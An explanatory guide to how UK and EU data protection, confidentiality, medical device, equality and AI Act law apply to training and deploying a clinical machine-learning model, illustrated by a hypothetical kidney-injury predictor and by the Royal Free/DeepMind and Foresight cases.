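# Accountability, explainability and fairness requirements for clinical machine learning under UK and European health data law

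## What is a clinical machine-learning model, and which laws govern it?

A clinical machine-learning model is a computer program, fitted to patient data, whose output (a prediction, classification or recommendation) clinicians use in care. Hospitals use such models to read scans, sort referrals and flag patients who may soon get worse. Many begin as research. A team gets access to records that hospitals collected while treating people, fits a model to them, and then wants to publish the model, sell it or use it on a ward.

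No single statute covers that journey in either the UK or the European Union. Data protection law, the duty of confidentiality, medical device law, equality law and, in the EU, the AI Act each cover part of it. Together they determine who is accountable for a model, what patients and clinicians have a right to know about it, and when it is unlawful for it to work worse for some patients than for others. Their requirements also conflict. For example, a hospital may want to know how a model reaches its answers, or how well it performs for Black women over 70, but those details come from confidential records, and privacy law limits how much anyone may disclose.

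### How a model is fitted to records

Suppose a research team in England wants to predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors can often limit if they catch it early. The team gets access to 200,000 pseudonymised hospital records, which contain no names or NHS numbers, but somebody else holds information that could link each record back to a person. The team works in a secure research environment, a controlled computer system where approved researchers can analyse records but not download them. When the model is ready, hospitals in Leeds and Dublin start using it.

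Each record holds some inputs (age, blood results, current drugs) and an outcome: whether this patient went on to have a kidney injury. Fitting a model means finding a formula that turns the inputs into a good guess at the outcome. One of the simplest, logistic regression, multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

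The x's are the patient's inputs, and the b's are the model's parameters, the numbers the computer has to find. Suppose they are −4.0 for the constant b₀, 0.3 for each decade of age over 50, 1.2 for raised creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly) and 0.8 for a drug that strains the kidneys. A 70-year-old with both risk factors has z = −4.0 + 0.6 + 1.2 + 0.8 = −1.4, a predicted risk of about 20%. A 70-year-old with neither has z = −3.4, a predicted risk of about 3%.

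To find those numbers, the computer starts from arbitrary values, predicts every patient's risk and gives each prediction a penalty based on what happened. A common penalty is −ln(p) for a patient who had the injury and −ln(1 − p) for one who did not, so a 20% prediction gets a penalty of about 1.6 if the injury occurred and 0.2 if it didn't. The program adjusts each parameter in whichever direction lowers the average penalty, and repeats until the average stops falling. Researchers hold some records back, perhaps 40,000 of the 200,000, and test the finished model on those, because a model could look good just by fitting the quirks of the patients it was trained on.

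A logistic regression might have thirty parameters, few enough for a doctor to read on a page. A neural network, which feeds the results of many such formulas into further formulas, can have millions, few of which mean much on their own. Both kinds of model are files of numbers computed from 200,000 people's records. Clinicians will want to know what the numbers mean, and the people in the records may want to know whether the numbers could be used to identify them.

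### Four stages and the laws that apply to them

The kidney model goes through four stages. First, the team trains it on research data, meaning records used for a study or to develop a model, not to treat the patients in them. Second, staff at the secure environment check the model file for information about individuals, a step called disclosure control, and decide whether to release it. Third, a manufacturer seeks approval for it as a medical device, because software meant to diagnose or predict disease in individual patients is legally a device, as a scanner is. Fourth, the model is used in care to score patients in Leeds and Dublin, most of whom were not in the training data.

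The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people some control over information about them and makes the controller, the body that decides why and how to use that information, accountable for its use. Special category data, which includes data on health, genetics and ethnicity, gets extra protection. Brexit created two versions, the UK GDPR and the EU GDPR, which have diverged since the UK passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

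The common-law duty of confidentiality, developed by judges, predates the GDPR. It protects what patients tell the people who treat them, so a hospital needs consent, a basis in statute or a strong public interest before it passes identifiable records to anyone outside the care team. The duty applies alongside the GDPR, and complying with one does not guarantee complying with the other.

Medical device law is meant to keep unsafe or ineffective devices off the market. A manufacturer must show that its product is safe and performs as intended, and must keep monitoring it after sale. The EU has the Medical Devices Regulation (MDR) and a separate regulation for laboratory tests, the IVDR. Great Britain has the Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on older EU directives.

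The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to health, safety and fundamental rights, and places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems. Those duties cover training data, bias, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. The Act excludes systems developed and used solely for scientific research, so it applies to the kidney model only once someone supplies it for care in the EU.

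The European Health Data Space Regulation aims to let electronic health records follow patients across EU borders and to open health data to researchers on common terms. A researcher will apply to a national body for a permit and then work inside a secure processing environment, which is the EU's legal term for a secure research environment. The kidney team uses only UK records, so it doesn't need to go through this process, but it would if it wanted to refit the model on Irish records.

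Equality law forbids service providers, including hospitals, from treating people worse because of characteristics such as sex, race, age or disability. It also forbids apparently neutral practices that put one group at a disadvantage without good justification. The main statutes are the Equality Act 2010 in Great Britain and the Equal Status Acts in Ireland.

| Law | Where it applies to the kidney model | Regulator |
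|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR | Training, release and use in Leeds, wherever the data are personal | Information Commission |
| EU GDPR | Use in Dublin | Data Protection Commission (Ireland) |
| Duty of confidentiality | Training, use, and release if the model could reveal a patient | The courts; in England and Wales the Health Research Authority can approve research use without consent |
| UK device law | Approval for Leeds, and monitoring during use | Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) |
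| EU device law | Approval for Dublin, and monitoring during use | Health Products Regulatory Authority (Ireland); independent notified bodies do the checks before sale |
| EU AI Act | Approval for Dublin and use there, mostly from 2 August 2028 | National market surveillance authorities |
| European Health Data Space Regulation | Training, if the team adds EU records, from March 2029 | National health data access bodies |
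| Equality law | Use in care | Equality and Human Rights Commission (Great Britain); Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission |

The Information Commission took over from the Information Commissioner's Office on 30 September 2026, with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026).

### The calendar

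Data protection, confidentiality, device and equality law already apply in both the UK and the EU, while the EU's AI Act is taking effect in stages. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its high-risk duties were due to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "Digital Omnibus on AI", entered into force on 27 July 2026. It kept medical devices under the high-risk rules but delayed their start date to 2 August 2028, because neither the technical standards that manufacturers would follow nor the national authorities that would check them were ready on time.

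A separate date, 2 December 2027, applies to the stand-alone uses listed in Annex III of the Act. In health, these include triaging emergency patients, deciding who is eligible for public healthcare, and pricing life and health insurance. Some triage tools are also medical devices. The amendment requires their providers to follow the assessment procedure in device law, but a cautious provider would still plan for the earlier date.

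| Date | What starts or falls due |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment to the AI Act enters into force |
| 26 March 2027 | General start date of the European Health Data Space Regulation |
| 1 August 2027 | Deadline for Commission guidelines on meeting AI Act and product-law duties together |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for the Commission to specify which duplicate AI Act duties it will trim |
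| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for Annex III uses |
| 28 January 2028 | Last day for device-law notified bodies to apply for designation under the AI Act |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for medical devices |
| 26 March 2029 | Research access under the European Health Data Space starts for most kinds of data |
| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |
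| 26 March 2031 | Research access extends to genetic and some other data |

The 2030 entry comes from a grace period. If a manufacturer has put even one unit of a model on the EU market before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the high-risk duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. So if Dublin buys the kidney model in 2027, the duties may not apply to it until 2030, and then only because the model is meant for public authorities, which probably include public hospitals. But developers refit clinical models as patients and treatments change, so how long the grace period lasts in practice will depend on how much refitting counts as a "significant" design change.

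### Which devices count as high-risk

The test has two parts, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's guide for manufacturers. The AI system must be a product under the device regulations, or a safety component of one, and device law must require an outside body to assess that product before sale. The firm expects the vast majority of AI-enabled devices to meet both conditions. The main exceptions are devices in Class I, the lowest risk class, which manufacturers can often certify themselves.

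The kidney model is high-risk on this test. The software is itself the device, and the MDR generally puts software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions in Class IIa or above, where a notified body must be involved.

The 2026 amendment slightly narrowed the test. A component that serves only convenience, efficiency, user assistance or non-safety quality control no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health. An example is a CT scanner feature that only suggests a better order for the day's appointments. The test also no longer covers a product that needs third-party assessment solely for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference. These changes help firms that build small AI features into hardware, but they don't affect the kidney model.

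### The dispute over moving devices out of the AI Act

Medical devices nearly left this regime. Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The high-risk duties apply directly to products in Section A. Almost none of the Act applies to products in Section B, which include cars and aircraft, and the EU is supposed to write matching requirements into their product laws later. During the omnibus negotiations, the Parliament proposed moving the device regulations from Section A to Section B. The deal reached in early May 2026 kept devices in Section A and moved only machinery.

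The same change is still pending in another bill, COM(2025) 1023, which the European Commission proposed on 16 December 2025. It would revise the MDR and the IVDR and move them to Section B. The Commission would then have to add AI requirements to device law through implementing acts that take the AI Act's high-risk chapter into account (Kaufmann, Eisenmenger and Fröhlich, 2026, *Simplification for AI Medical Devices?*).

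The Parliament's public health committee voted on the revision on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's text, with some changes, according to *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*, a report from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. On the day of the vote, TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing bodies and so has a financial interest in testing, warned that exemptions from the AI Act could create new risks for patients. The move to Section B therefore seems to have survived the committee in some form. The revision is still a proposal, and 2 August 2028 stands until Parliament and the Council agree on one text.

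Industry argues that one product should have one rulebook. MedTech Europe (2026), the manufacturers' trade association, wants AI requirements inside device law so that companies avoid overlapping obligations, and says this can be done without lowering standards of safety and performance. It sees the revision as the next chance to get what the omnibus didn't deliver. The complaint has a real basis. *Medical devices* (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026), written for the Parliament's research service, reports that an official evaluation of the current device rules found unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks, and the AI Act's duties will come on top of those rules. The European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU on behalf of employers, unions and civil society, also welcomed the revision, by 191 votes to none with 4 abstentions (EESC, 2026). But most of the bill has nothing to do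 with AI, so that vote is weak evidence about Section B.

The case against comes from health campaigners and academics. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk*, which three legal scholars wrote in March 2026 for a non-profit that works on medicines policy, attacked the move when it was part of the omnibus, and the objections carry over:

- Protection would depend on acts that the Commission has yet to write, with no guarantee of when they would come or what they would cover.
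- Device law tests safety and performance, and does not fully deal with biased training data, opacity or unequal results across patient groups.
- The AI Act puts duties on hospitals as well as manufacturers. Device law mostly does not, although much of the risk arises in how clinicians use a model.
- Scattering AI rules across product laws would bring fragmentation and delay rather than simplicity.

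The scholars' argument about timing is now somewhat weaker. They wanted safeguards in place immediately, but the omnibus has already delayed them until 2028. Their argument about hospitals looks much stronger, given the machinery deal. When the European Parliament and Council moved machinery to Section B, they gave the Commission until 2 August 2028 to carry over the AI Act's technical requirements and a few of the manufacturer's duties, such as quality management and incident reporting. They did not include the duties of organisations that use high-risk systems. If devices were moved the same way, a deadline could address the concern about delay, but the Dublin hospital's own obligations under the AI Act would disappear unless lawmakers deliberately wrote them into device law. So would the duty to support staff's AI literacy, which already applies, and the new permission in Article 4a to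 use sensitive data to look for bias.

Industry's complaint about duplication is also somewhat weaker than it was. The amended Act uses only the assessment procedure in device law, and the notified body checks the AI requirements as part of it. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must also specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that manufacturers can drop the matching AI Act duty. Nobody can yet say how much this will reduce the duplication. Manufacturers will have a fair point if it hardly changes, but if it falls a lot, the argument for Section B mostly disappears.

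The proposal also relaxes the classification rules for certain devices, as Trevino notes in *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, a trade-press column of September 2026. This less-noticed change could matter as much, because a device is high-risk under the AI Act only if it needs outside assessment. Any AI device that moved into a self-certified class would therefore stop being high-risk, whichever section of Annex I the device regulations ended up in.

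### The UK and Northern Ireland

The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. In Leeds, data protection, confidentiality, device and equality law govern the kidney model, along with any guidance that regulators issue under them. But the Act covers anyone who places an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based. A UK company could therefore have legal duties to its Dublin customer that it does not have to its Leeds customer, even though both use the same model.

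Northern Ireland follows a mix of EU and UK law. The MDR and IVDR apply there under the Windsor Framework, the post-Brexit agreement that keeps it aligned with many EU rules on goods. The UK GDPR also applies, as do Northern Ireland's own equality statutes, since most of the Equality Act 2010 does not extend there. The AI Act came after Brexit, and a new EU law of that kind is added to the Framework only if the UK and the EU agree.

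The Section B dispute could therefore affect Northern Ireland. Amendments to EU laws already on the list normally take effect there automatically, unless members of its Assembly trigger a procedure for objecting. If the EU moved its AI requirements for devices into the MDR, they would probably take effect in Northern Ireland by this route, which the AI Act itself cannot do.

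## What must researchers do and record when they train a model on patient records?

Under the GDPR, the controller is responsible for the 200,000 records behind the kidney model. The principles in Article 5(1) require it to use personal data lawfully, fairly and openly for stated purposes, use no more than is needed for those purposes, keep the data accurate and secure, and store it no longer than necessary. Article 5(2), the accountability principle, requires the controller to be able to show that it complies. A team that can't show the reasons for its choices breaches Article 5(2), even if those reasons were good and no patient is harmed.

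### Working out who is responsible

Suppose the research team works for a university, an English hospital trust supplied the records, and a company will sell the finished model. The trust is the controller of the records it keeps for care. The university decides what to study and how, so it is a controller for the study. The operator of the secure research environment is usually a processor, which handles data only on a controller's instructions and under a contract that includes the terms Article 28 requires.

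If the company only buys a licence once the model is trained, it has no responsibility for the training. If it helps to choose the outcome and the inputs, it is probably a joint controller with the university, and Article 26 requires the two to agree who will inform patients and handle their requests. This applies even if the company's staff never see a record, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2018, in cases about Facebook pages and Jehovah's Witnesses' door-to-door notes, that a joint controller need not have access to the data.

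The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national regulators agree on how to interpret data protection law, advises assessing and recording these roles, particularly when several bodies draft a protocol or a public body works with a company. This advice is in its *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026), a draft dated 15 April 2026. Public consultation ran until 25 June, according to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026).

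### A lawful basis and a condition for health data

Each controller needs one of the six lawful bases in Article 6. The trust and the university would normally rely on their public tasks. The company would probably rely on legitimate interests. To meet the three-step test for that basis, it must identify a lawful, specific and real interest, show that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and check that patients' interests don't outweigh it. The EDPB's draft treats research as a legitimate interest whether or not anyone profits from it, and lets controllers give it significant weight in the balance.

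Processing health data also requires a condition from Article 9. UK teams usually rely on the research condition, which the Data Protection Act 2018 makes available if the research is in the public interest and has proper safeguards. In the EU, the research condition depends on EU or national law, which varies between countries. Irish regulations from 2018, for example, make explicit consent a standard safeguard in health research, unless a national committee waives it because the public interest significantly outweighs the need for consent.

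Researchers can also rely on consent as their legal basis. If they can't yet say exactly what they will study, the EDPB accepts "broad" consent to an area of research, with extra safeguards to make up for the vagueness, or "dynamic" consent, where people decide project by project. Neither works well for 200,000 old records, because many of the patients will have moved or died, and those who reply may differ medically from those who don't.

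### When model development counts as research

The trust collected its records to treat people, and the GDPR normally restricts their reuse for a new purpose. However, the EDPB's draft presumes that research is compatible with the original purpose, so the controller can skip the usual compatibility test, though it must still check that the processing is lawful. The controller can also store data for longer when it is used for research.

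Only genuine research qualifies, and the EDPB uses six factors to identify it:

- a methodical approach, such as a research plan
- ethical standards
- results that others can check, and that the team shares
- independence, with qualified researchers in charge
- the aim of adding to society's knowledge and wellbeing
- the potential to contribute something new

A project that meets all six can be presumed to be research. One that doesn't may still qualify, but the controller has to justify treating it as research. Projects with commercial motives can qualify too. One of the EDPB's examples is a start-up that studies bias in generative AI with a university, under ethical review, and publishes a paper. The kidney study would qualify on the same grounds. A company that later refits the model every quarter to keep its product competitive, and publishes nothing, would find it much harder to qualify.

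UK law defines scientific research more loosely than EU law. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it means any research that can "reasonably be described as scientific", whether publicly or privately funded, commercial or not. The government's summary of the Act calls this a clarification, and the EU GDPR's recitals also mention privately funded research and technological development. But the UK statute has no equivalent of the EDPB's checklist, so the company's quarterly refit is more likely to qualify as scientific research under UK law than under EU law.

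The Act also lets people consent to an area of research, and it treats research with the required safeguards as compatible with the purpose for which a controller first collected the data. If the controller collected the data on the basis of consent, it normally needs fresh consent to reuse it this way. Hospitals seldom rely on GDPR consent to keep medical records, so this exception affects few clinical models. The main data protection changes took effect on 5 February 2026.

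### Safeguards, the impact assessment and the file

Article 89 makes the research exemptions conditional on safeguards. The EDPB says researchers should use anonymous information if that is sufficient, pseudonymised data if not, and directly identifying data only where strictly necessary. It also lists ethical oversight, secure processing environments, confidentiality agreements and protective measures for publication as safeguards. The UK now has its own version in Articles 84A to 84D of the UK GDPR. Research does not meet the UK requirements if it is likely to cause someone substantial damage or distress or, except in approved medical research, if it serves decisions about a particular person. The kidney team therefore can't use its training run to select individual patients for treatment without ethics committee approval.

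Article 35 requires an impact assessment before any processing likely to put people at high risk, which includes large-scale use of health data. The assessment must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to patients and set out measures to reduce them. For the kidney model, that means explaining why the team needs 200,000 records when 50,000 might do, and why it needs postcodes or ethnicity. If the risk stays high despite the measures, the controller must consult the regulator before starting. Many controllers do not publish their assessments, and the law does not require them to.

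| Document | Source in the GDPR | What the kidney team would put in it |
|---|---|---|
| Record of processing | Article 30 | Purposes, types of patient and data, recipients, storage periods, security |
| Impact assessment | Article 35 | Need for each input, risks of identification, measures taken |
| Joint controllers' arrangement | Article 26 | Whether the university or the company informs patients and answers requests |
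| Processor contract | Article 28 | Instructions to the operator of the secure environment |
| Legitimate-interests assessment | Articles 5(2) and 6(1)(f) | The company's interest and the balance against patients' interests |
| Public notice | Article 14(5)(b) | What the study does, whose records it uses, how to object |

If these documents meet only the minimum requirements, a regulator couldn't use them to work out which records went into which version of the model. The GDPR doesn't specifically require a record of this, but a careful team will keep one anyway, including the date of each data extract, the rules for including patients, the records removed after objections, and the location of every copy of the model. From August 2028, the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to document where their training data came from and why it was originally collected. A manufacturer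 that buys the kidney model in 2028 can't reconstruct this information if the university didn't record it in 2026.

### Patients who were never told

Most people in the kidney dataset will not get a letter about it. Article 14 normally requires a controller to inform people when it obtains their data from someone else. The article makes an exception where informing them is impossible, would take disproportionate effort or would seriously impair the research. The university could plausibly claim this exception for 200,000 people with old addresses. If it does, it must protect them in other ways, including by making the information public.

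A hospital that collects data directly from patients comes under Article 13 of the GDPR, which differs between the EU and the UK. The EU version has no disproportionate-effort exception, so a Dublin hospital that wants to train a model on its own patients' records has to tell them first, unless they already know. The 2025 Act added one for research to the UK version, so a hospital in Leeds can use a public notice instead.

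Patients' other rights are also weaker in research. A controller can refuse to erase a record if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and can reject an objection if it needs the data for a task in the public interest. UK law adds exemptions from the rights of access, correction and restriction, but only where honouring them would prevent or seriously impair the research. If the controller can't tell which pseudonymised record belongs to the person asking, Article 11 excuses it from most requests until that person supplies enough information to identify the record.

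The remaining duty is mainly to be open with the public. The EDPB expects controllers to keep notices available for as long as the processing lasts and to update them when it changes. A controller without access to the data still has this duty, although the processor may answer patients on its behalf. Patients can also complain to the regulator. But they can use these protections only if they know the study exists, so a vague or missing public entry is a more serious failing than it might look.

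### Confidentiality and the opt-out in the UK

The team must also satisfy the duty of confidentiality, which the government's guidance on *NHS England’s protection of patient data* lists separately from the UK GDPR. If university staff need to see names or NHS numbers to link records or remove identifiers, and patients haven't consented, the trust needs some other authority to give them access.

In England and Wales, that authority usually comes from section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006 and regulations under it, which can lift the duty of confidentiality for medical purposes. The Confidentiality Advisory Group, an independent panel, considers whether the team could practicably ask for consent or use less identifiable data, and whether the public benefit justifies the disclosure. The Health Research Authority then decides on research applications. Approval lifts only the duty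 of confidentiality, so the team must still meet the other legal requirements, including having a lawful basis and safeguards.

The duty of confidence may stop applying once someone has properly removed the identifiers. In the Source Informatics case of 1999, the Court of Appeal decided that pharmacists who passed on anonymised prescription data did not breach confidence. The GDPR is stricter and treats pseudonymised data as personal, at least when the holder can reverse the pseudonymisation. A dataset can therefore fall outside the duty of confidence and still be subject to the GDPR.

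This mismatch limits the national data opt-out, which lets patients in England refuse the use of their confidential information for research and planning. The opt-out generally applies where a project relies on section 251, but not to data that the NHS classes as anonymised. NHS England has often classed pseudonymised records as anonymised, so a patient can opt out and still have their record in the kidney model's training data.

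Many people nevertheless express distrust by opting out. Stanciuc (2026), in *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*, reported about 60,000 more opt-outs in four months, which the minister blamed on mistrust of Palantir, the American company that supplies the NHS's data platform. The June 2026 minutes of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (2026) mention anecdotal evidence that objections rise when projects don't involve patients adequately. If the people who opt out differ from those who stay, models trained on the remaining records will work less well for those who opted out.

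### Permits under the European Health Data Space

From 26 March 2029, a team in Dublin that wants Irish or other EU records will be able to apply to a health data access body under the European Health Data Space Regulation. The purposes for which the Regulation allows access include health research that benefits patients, including the training, testing and evaluation of algorithms in medical devices and AI systems. Companies can apply on the same terms as universities.

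Nobody may use the data, whatever their motives, to make decisions that harm the people it describes, to set insurance premiums or refuse cover, to make job offers less favourable, to advertise, or to develop harmful products such as tobacco. For example, researchers may train a kidney-risk model for hospitals but not for pricing life insurance.

The application must explain the purpose, the data needed and the safeguards. If the team wants pseudonymised records, it must also explain why anonymous information would not be enough. The access body normally has three months to decide, and can take three more. A permit can last up to ten years and can be extended once. The team can take only non-personal data out of the secure processing environment, which raises difficult questions about whether the trained model can leave. Under the Regulation, the team is the controller for its work under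 the permit and the access body is its processor, whereas UK projects have to negotiate these roles.

In return, the team must publish its results in anonymous form within 18 months of finishing. It must not try to identify anyone, and must tell the access body about significant findings that concern a patient's health. An access body can revoke the permit of a team that breaks the rules and bar it from the system for up to five years. It is unclear from the Regulation whether "results" include the fitted model. The more natural reading seems to be that a paper with performance figures is enough, because the Regulation also protects trade secrets, but this will probably be tested under the first permits.

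Patients can opt out at any time without giving reasons, and can later reverse that decision. Unlike the English opt-out, this one covers pseudonymised records, so it will keep people who opt out from being included in datasets for training clinical models. It doesn't undo existing permits, and member states may override it for public bodies with important public-interest purposes.

### The Royal Free and DeepMind

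The best-known British failure also involved acute kidney injury. In 2015 the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust gave DeepMind, Google's AI company, identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to test the clinical safety of Streams, a phone app DeepMind was building to warn clinicians when a blood test suggested kidney damage. Streams used a fixed NHS formula and no machine learning.

The trust argued that testing counted as direct care, for which patients' agreement can be assumed. In July 2017 the ICO, the regulator at the time, rejected this argument. People who had once visited the hospital would not have expected this use of their records, nobody had told them about it, and the trust hadn't shown why a safety test needed 1.6 million records. The ICO ruled against the trust rather than DeepMind because the trust was the controller and DeepMind was its processor.

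The ICO imposed no fine. The trust had to sign an undertaking to follow the law and commission an audit of the trial, according to a press report that techyes reposted as *Google deepmind royal free 2015 data deal ico ruling illegal*. DeepMind admits in the report that it underestimated the complexity of the NHS and its rules on patient data. A patient later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of everyone affected, but the High Court threw out the case in 2023 and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in 2024. The judges thought patients' situations varied too much for every member of the group to have a viable claim.

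### Foresight

Foresight was a much larger project that did involve training a model. Researchers at University College London and King's College London trained it on records of about 57 million people in England, inside NHS England's secure data environment. The model works much like a chatbot, but it predicts the next event in a medical history instead of the next word. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the data covered more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, including admissions, diagnoses and vaccinations.

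Part of the data came from GPs, under pandemic rules that allowed its use only for Covid-19 purposes. The researchers noted in their slides, *UK AI 2025* (2025), that the data were available for Covid-related research only and that the model had to stay in the secure environment. But the publicity in May 2025 went beyond Covid-19 and described predicting heart attacks and new diagnoses. The British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners then said they hadn't known anyone was training an AI model on the data. Their joint IT committee asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the ICO, and NHS England paused the project while its data protection officer carried out a review, as Pulse reported in *NHS England pauses ‘ground-breaking’ AI project following GP data concerns*.

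It is harder to establish how the project got approval. Much of the public account comes from medConfidential, a patient privacy group that is openly hostile to the project. In its complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), the group argued that Foresight went ahead under a broad agreement from 2020 on heart disease and Covid. According to the group, Health Data Research UK (HDR UK), the charity that coordinated the research, approved individual projects through its own board, and NHS England's independent advisers never reviewed Foresight. In its case study, NHS England refers to "rigorous approval processes" but doesn't say what they were.

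The complaint also cites June 2025 minutes that record NHS England's decisions to suspend Foresight and end the separate approval process. When HDR UK's pending projects went through ordinary review, the advisers declined to support most of them. This result is better evidence than the group's commentary because the review tested the charity's process against NHS England's own standard, but it doesn't prove that Foresight would have failed the same review.

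The parties also disagreed about whether the data were anonymised, as ministers claimed. medConfidential pointed out that a mother of three can probably be singled out by the dates of her deliveries alone, and that anyone who recognises one event in her record can find the rest of her linked history. The group is right on the legal point, because pseudonymised data remain personal data under the ICO's guidance.

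There is also a dispute about who was accountable. The minutes of NHS England's Advisory Group for Data (2025) name HDR UK as the applicant and a list of universities as the controllers under the agreement that Foresight used. But according to medConfidential's *The Adolescent Health Study*, the ICO concluded that NHS England was the controller and HDR UK was not. medConfidential disputes this, relying on a preprint that the researchers published in August 2026. It points out that the preprint gives an HDR UK email address for access requests, which proves very little. It also says that HDR UK ran the approvals, which would matter a lot if true, because choosing which projects may use the data looks like a controller's decision.

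Outsiders can't easily check any of this. The ICO withheld part of its correspondence with NHS England about the model when someone asked for it (ICO disclosure log, *IC-421499-H9Y4*, 2025). The investigation report doesn't seem to be public, according to medConfidential's *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026).

When NHS England stopped their access, the researchers had trained several versions of the model and run early evaluations but had not yet asked to export any results, according to their preprint as quoted by medConfidential. The project was still paused after the preprint came out.

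The rules on the GP data have since changed. NHS England's *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026* describes new ministerial directions, issued in February 2026, that allow sharing beyond Covid research. medConfidential presents this as the end of the Covid-only promise. But according to NHS England's notice to patients (2026), the wider sharing is limited to approved studies and to patients who have given explicit consent, or whose representatives have. This can help studies whose volunteers signed up, but not Foresight, which was trained on data from nearly everyone in England, almost none of whom were asked.

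### What happens to a model trained unlawfully

If a developer had no right to use the data it trained a model on, a regulator can do more than fine it. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which the Irish regulator requested, says a regulator may order the developer to erase the records it used unlawfully or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. The regulator should weigh how serious the breach was, the risk to the people concerned and the cost of a remedy, and it may accept retraining instead. Good documentation can therefore save a model from erasure, because a team that knows exactly which 5,000 patient records it should not have used can drop them and refit a logistic regression in minutes.

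The EDPB then considers three scenarios. Its opinion doesn't bind the UK's Information Commission, but it would guide the Irish regulator if the kidney model were used in Dublin.

Suppose the university trained the kidney model without a lawful basis, the model still contains personal data, and the university then ran it for a hospital while acting as a controller itself. If the regulator ordered the university to delete the data, it could no longer process that data in the model. Without such an order, the effect of the earlier breach would depend on the case, including whether training and use were separate purposes. If the university relied on legitimate interests for the later use, the earlier breach would count against it in the balancing test.

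**A different controller uses the model, and the model still contains personal data.** The Dublin hospital would be in this position if it bought the model. It would have to make an appropriate check that the developer didn't train the model unlawfully. It should ask where the data came from and whether a regulator or court has found a breach, and check more thoroughly where the risks to the people in the training data are greater. Under the AI Act, the manufacturer will have to declare that a high-risk system complies with EU data protection law, but the EDPB doesn't regard that declaration as conclusive. The hospital would be sensible to ask for the impact assessment as well.

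**The developer makes the model anonymous before anyone uses it.** If the developer can prove this, which is difficult, the GDPR doesn't apply to running the model, and the earlier breach doesn't make later use unlawful. The hospital still has to comply with the GDPR when it feeds its own patients' data into the model. An obvious objection is that a company could take records unlawfully, train on them, anonymise the model and keep the benefit. Regulators can still punish the company for the original training, but the hospital could carry on using the model. National law can be stricter. Italy's data protection code, which the EDPB mentions in a footnote, bars the use of data processed in breach of the rules.

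## Who answers for the model once it is used in care?

Once the kidney model starts scoring patients in Leeds and Dublin, the company that sells it, the hospital that uses it and the clinician who reads the scores share responsibility for whether the scores are right and for the data behind them. Many of their duties begin only when the research ends.

### Where research ends

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes purely scientific systems. Article 2(8) also excludes research, testing and development on any system before it reaches the market or goes into service, in company and university laboratories alike. This second exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

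Fitting the kidney model and checking it on the 40,000 held-back records therefore fall outside the Act. If the team then pilots it on a Dublin ward, where doctors see the scores and act on them, that is real-world testing, and the Article 2(8) exclusion no longer applies. The MDR also treats such a study as a clinical investigation, which needs ethical review and often the regulator's authorisation. A silent trial, where the model scores current patients but nobody sees the results, is harder to classify, because it runs on a live ward even though it can't change anyone's treatment. A cautious team would assume that the exclusion doesn't cover it.

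Article 2(8) stops applying once someone places the model on the market or puts it into service. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that both terms are broad. Placing on the market means supplying a system in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even free of charge. Putting into service includes an organisation's own first use of a system for its intended purpose.

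The university's position therefore depends on how it licenses the model. The Act defines the provider as the body that markets a system or puts it into service under its own name. A company that turns the file into a product and sells it under its own name is the provider. The university is the provider if it supplies the model directly to the Dublin hospital under the university's name, even though it is in England.

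Publishing the file for other researchers to study would normally still count as research. But an open-source licence doesn't exempt a high-risk system that someone places on the market. A hospital that downloaded the file and used it on patients would probably become the provider itself.

The UK has no AI statute that separates research from clinical use, and practitioners find the boundary unclear. The Health Research Authority has called for greater clarity about when AI work counts as research (*HRA welcomes new recommendations on AI regulation in healthcare*, 2026). Indemnity does not depend on this distinction. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, covers AI trials that involve a member trust diagnosing or treating NHS patients.

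### When a hospital builds its own model

Article 5(5) of the MDR lets a hospital make a device and use it on its own patients without a notified body or a CE mark, the label that shows a product meets EU rules. The hospital must still meet the MDR's general safety and performance requirements, run a quality management system, review how the device performs in use and publish a declaration about it. It can't pass the device to another legal entity or make it on an industrial scale. It must explain in writing why no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs as well. If the company already sells its kidney model, the Dublin hospital would have to show, for example, that the model performs badly for its patients before it could build its own.

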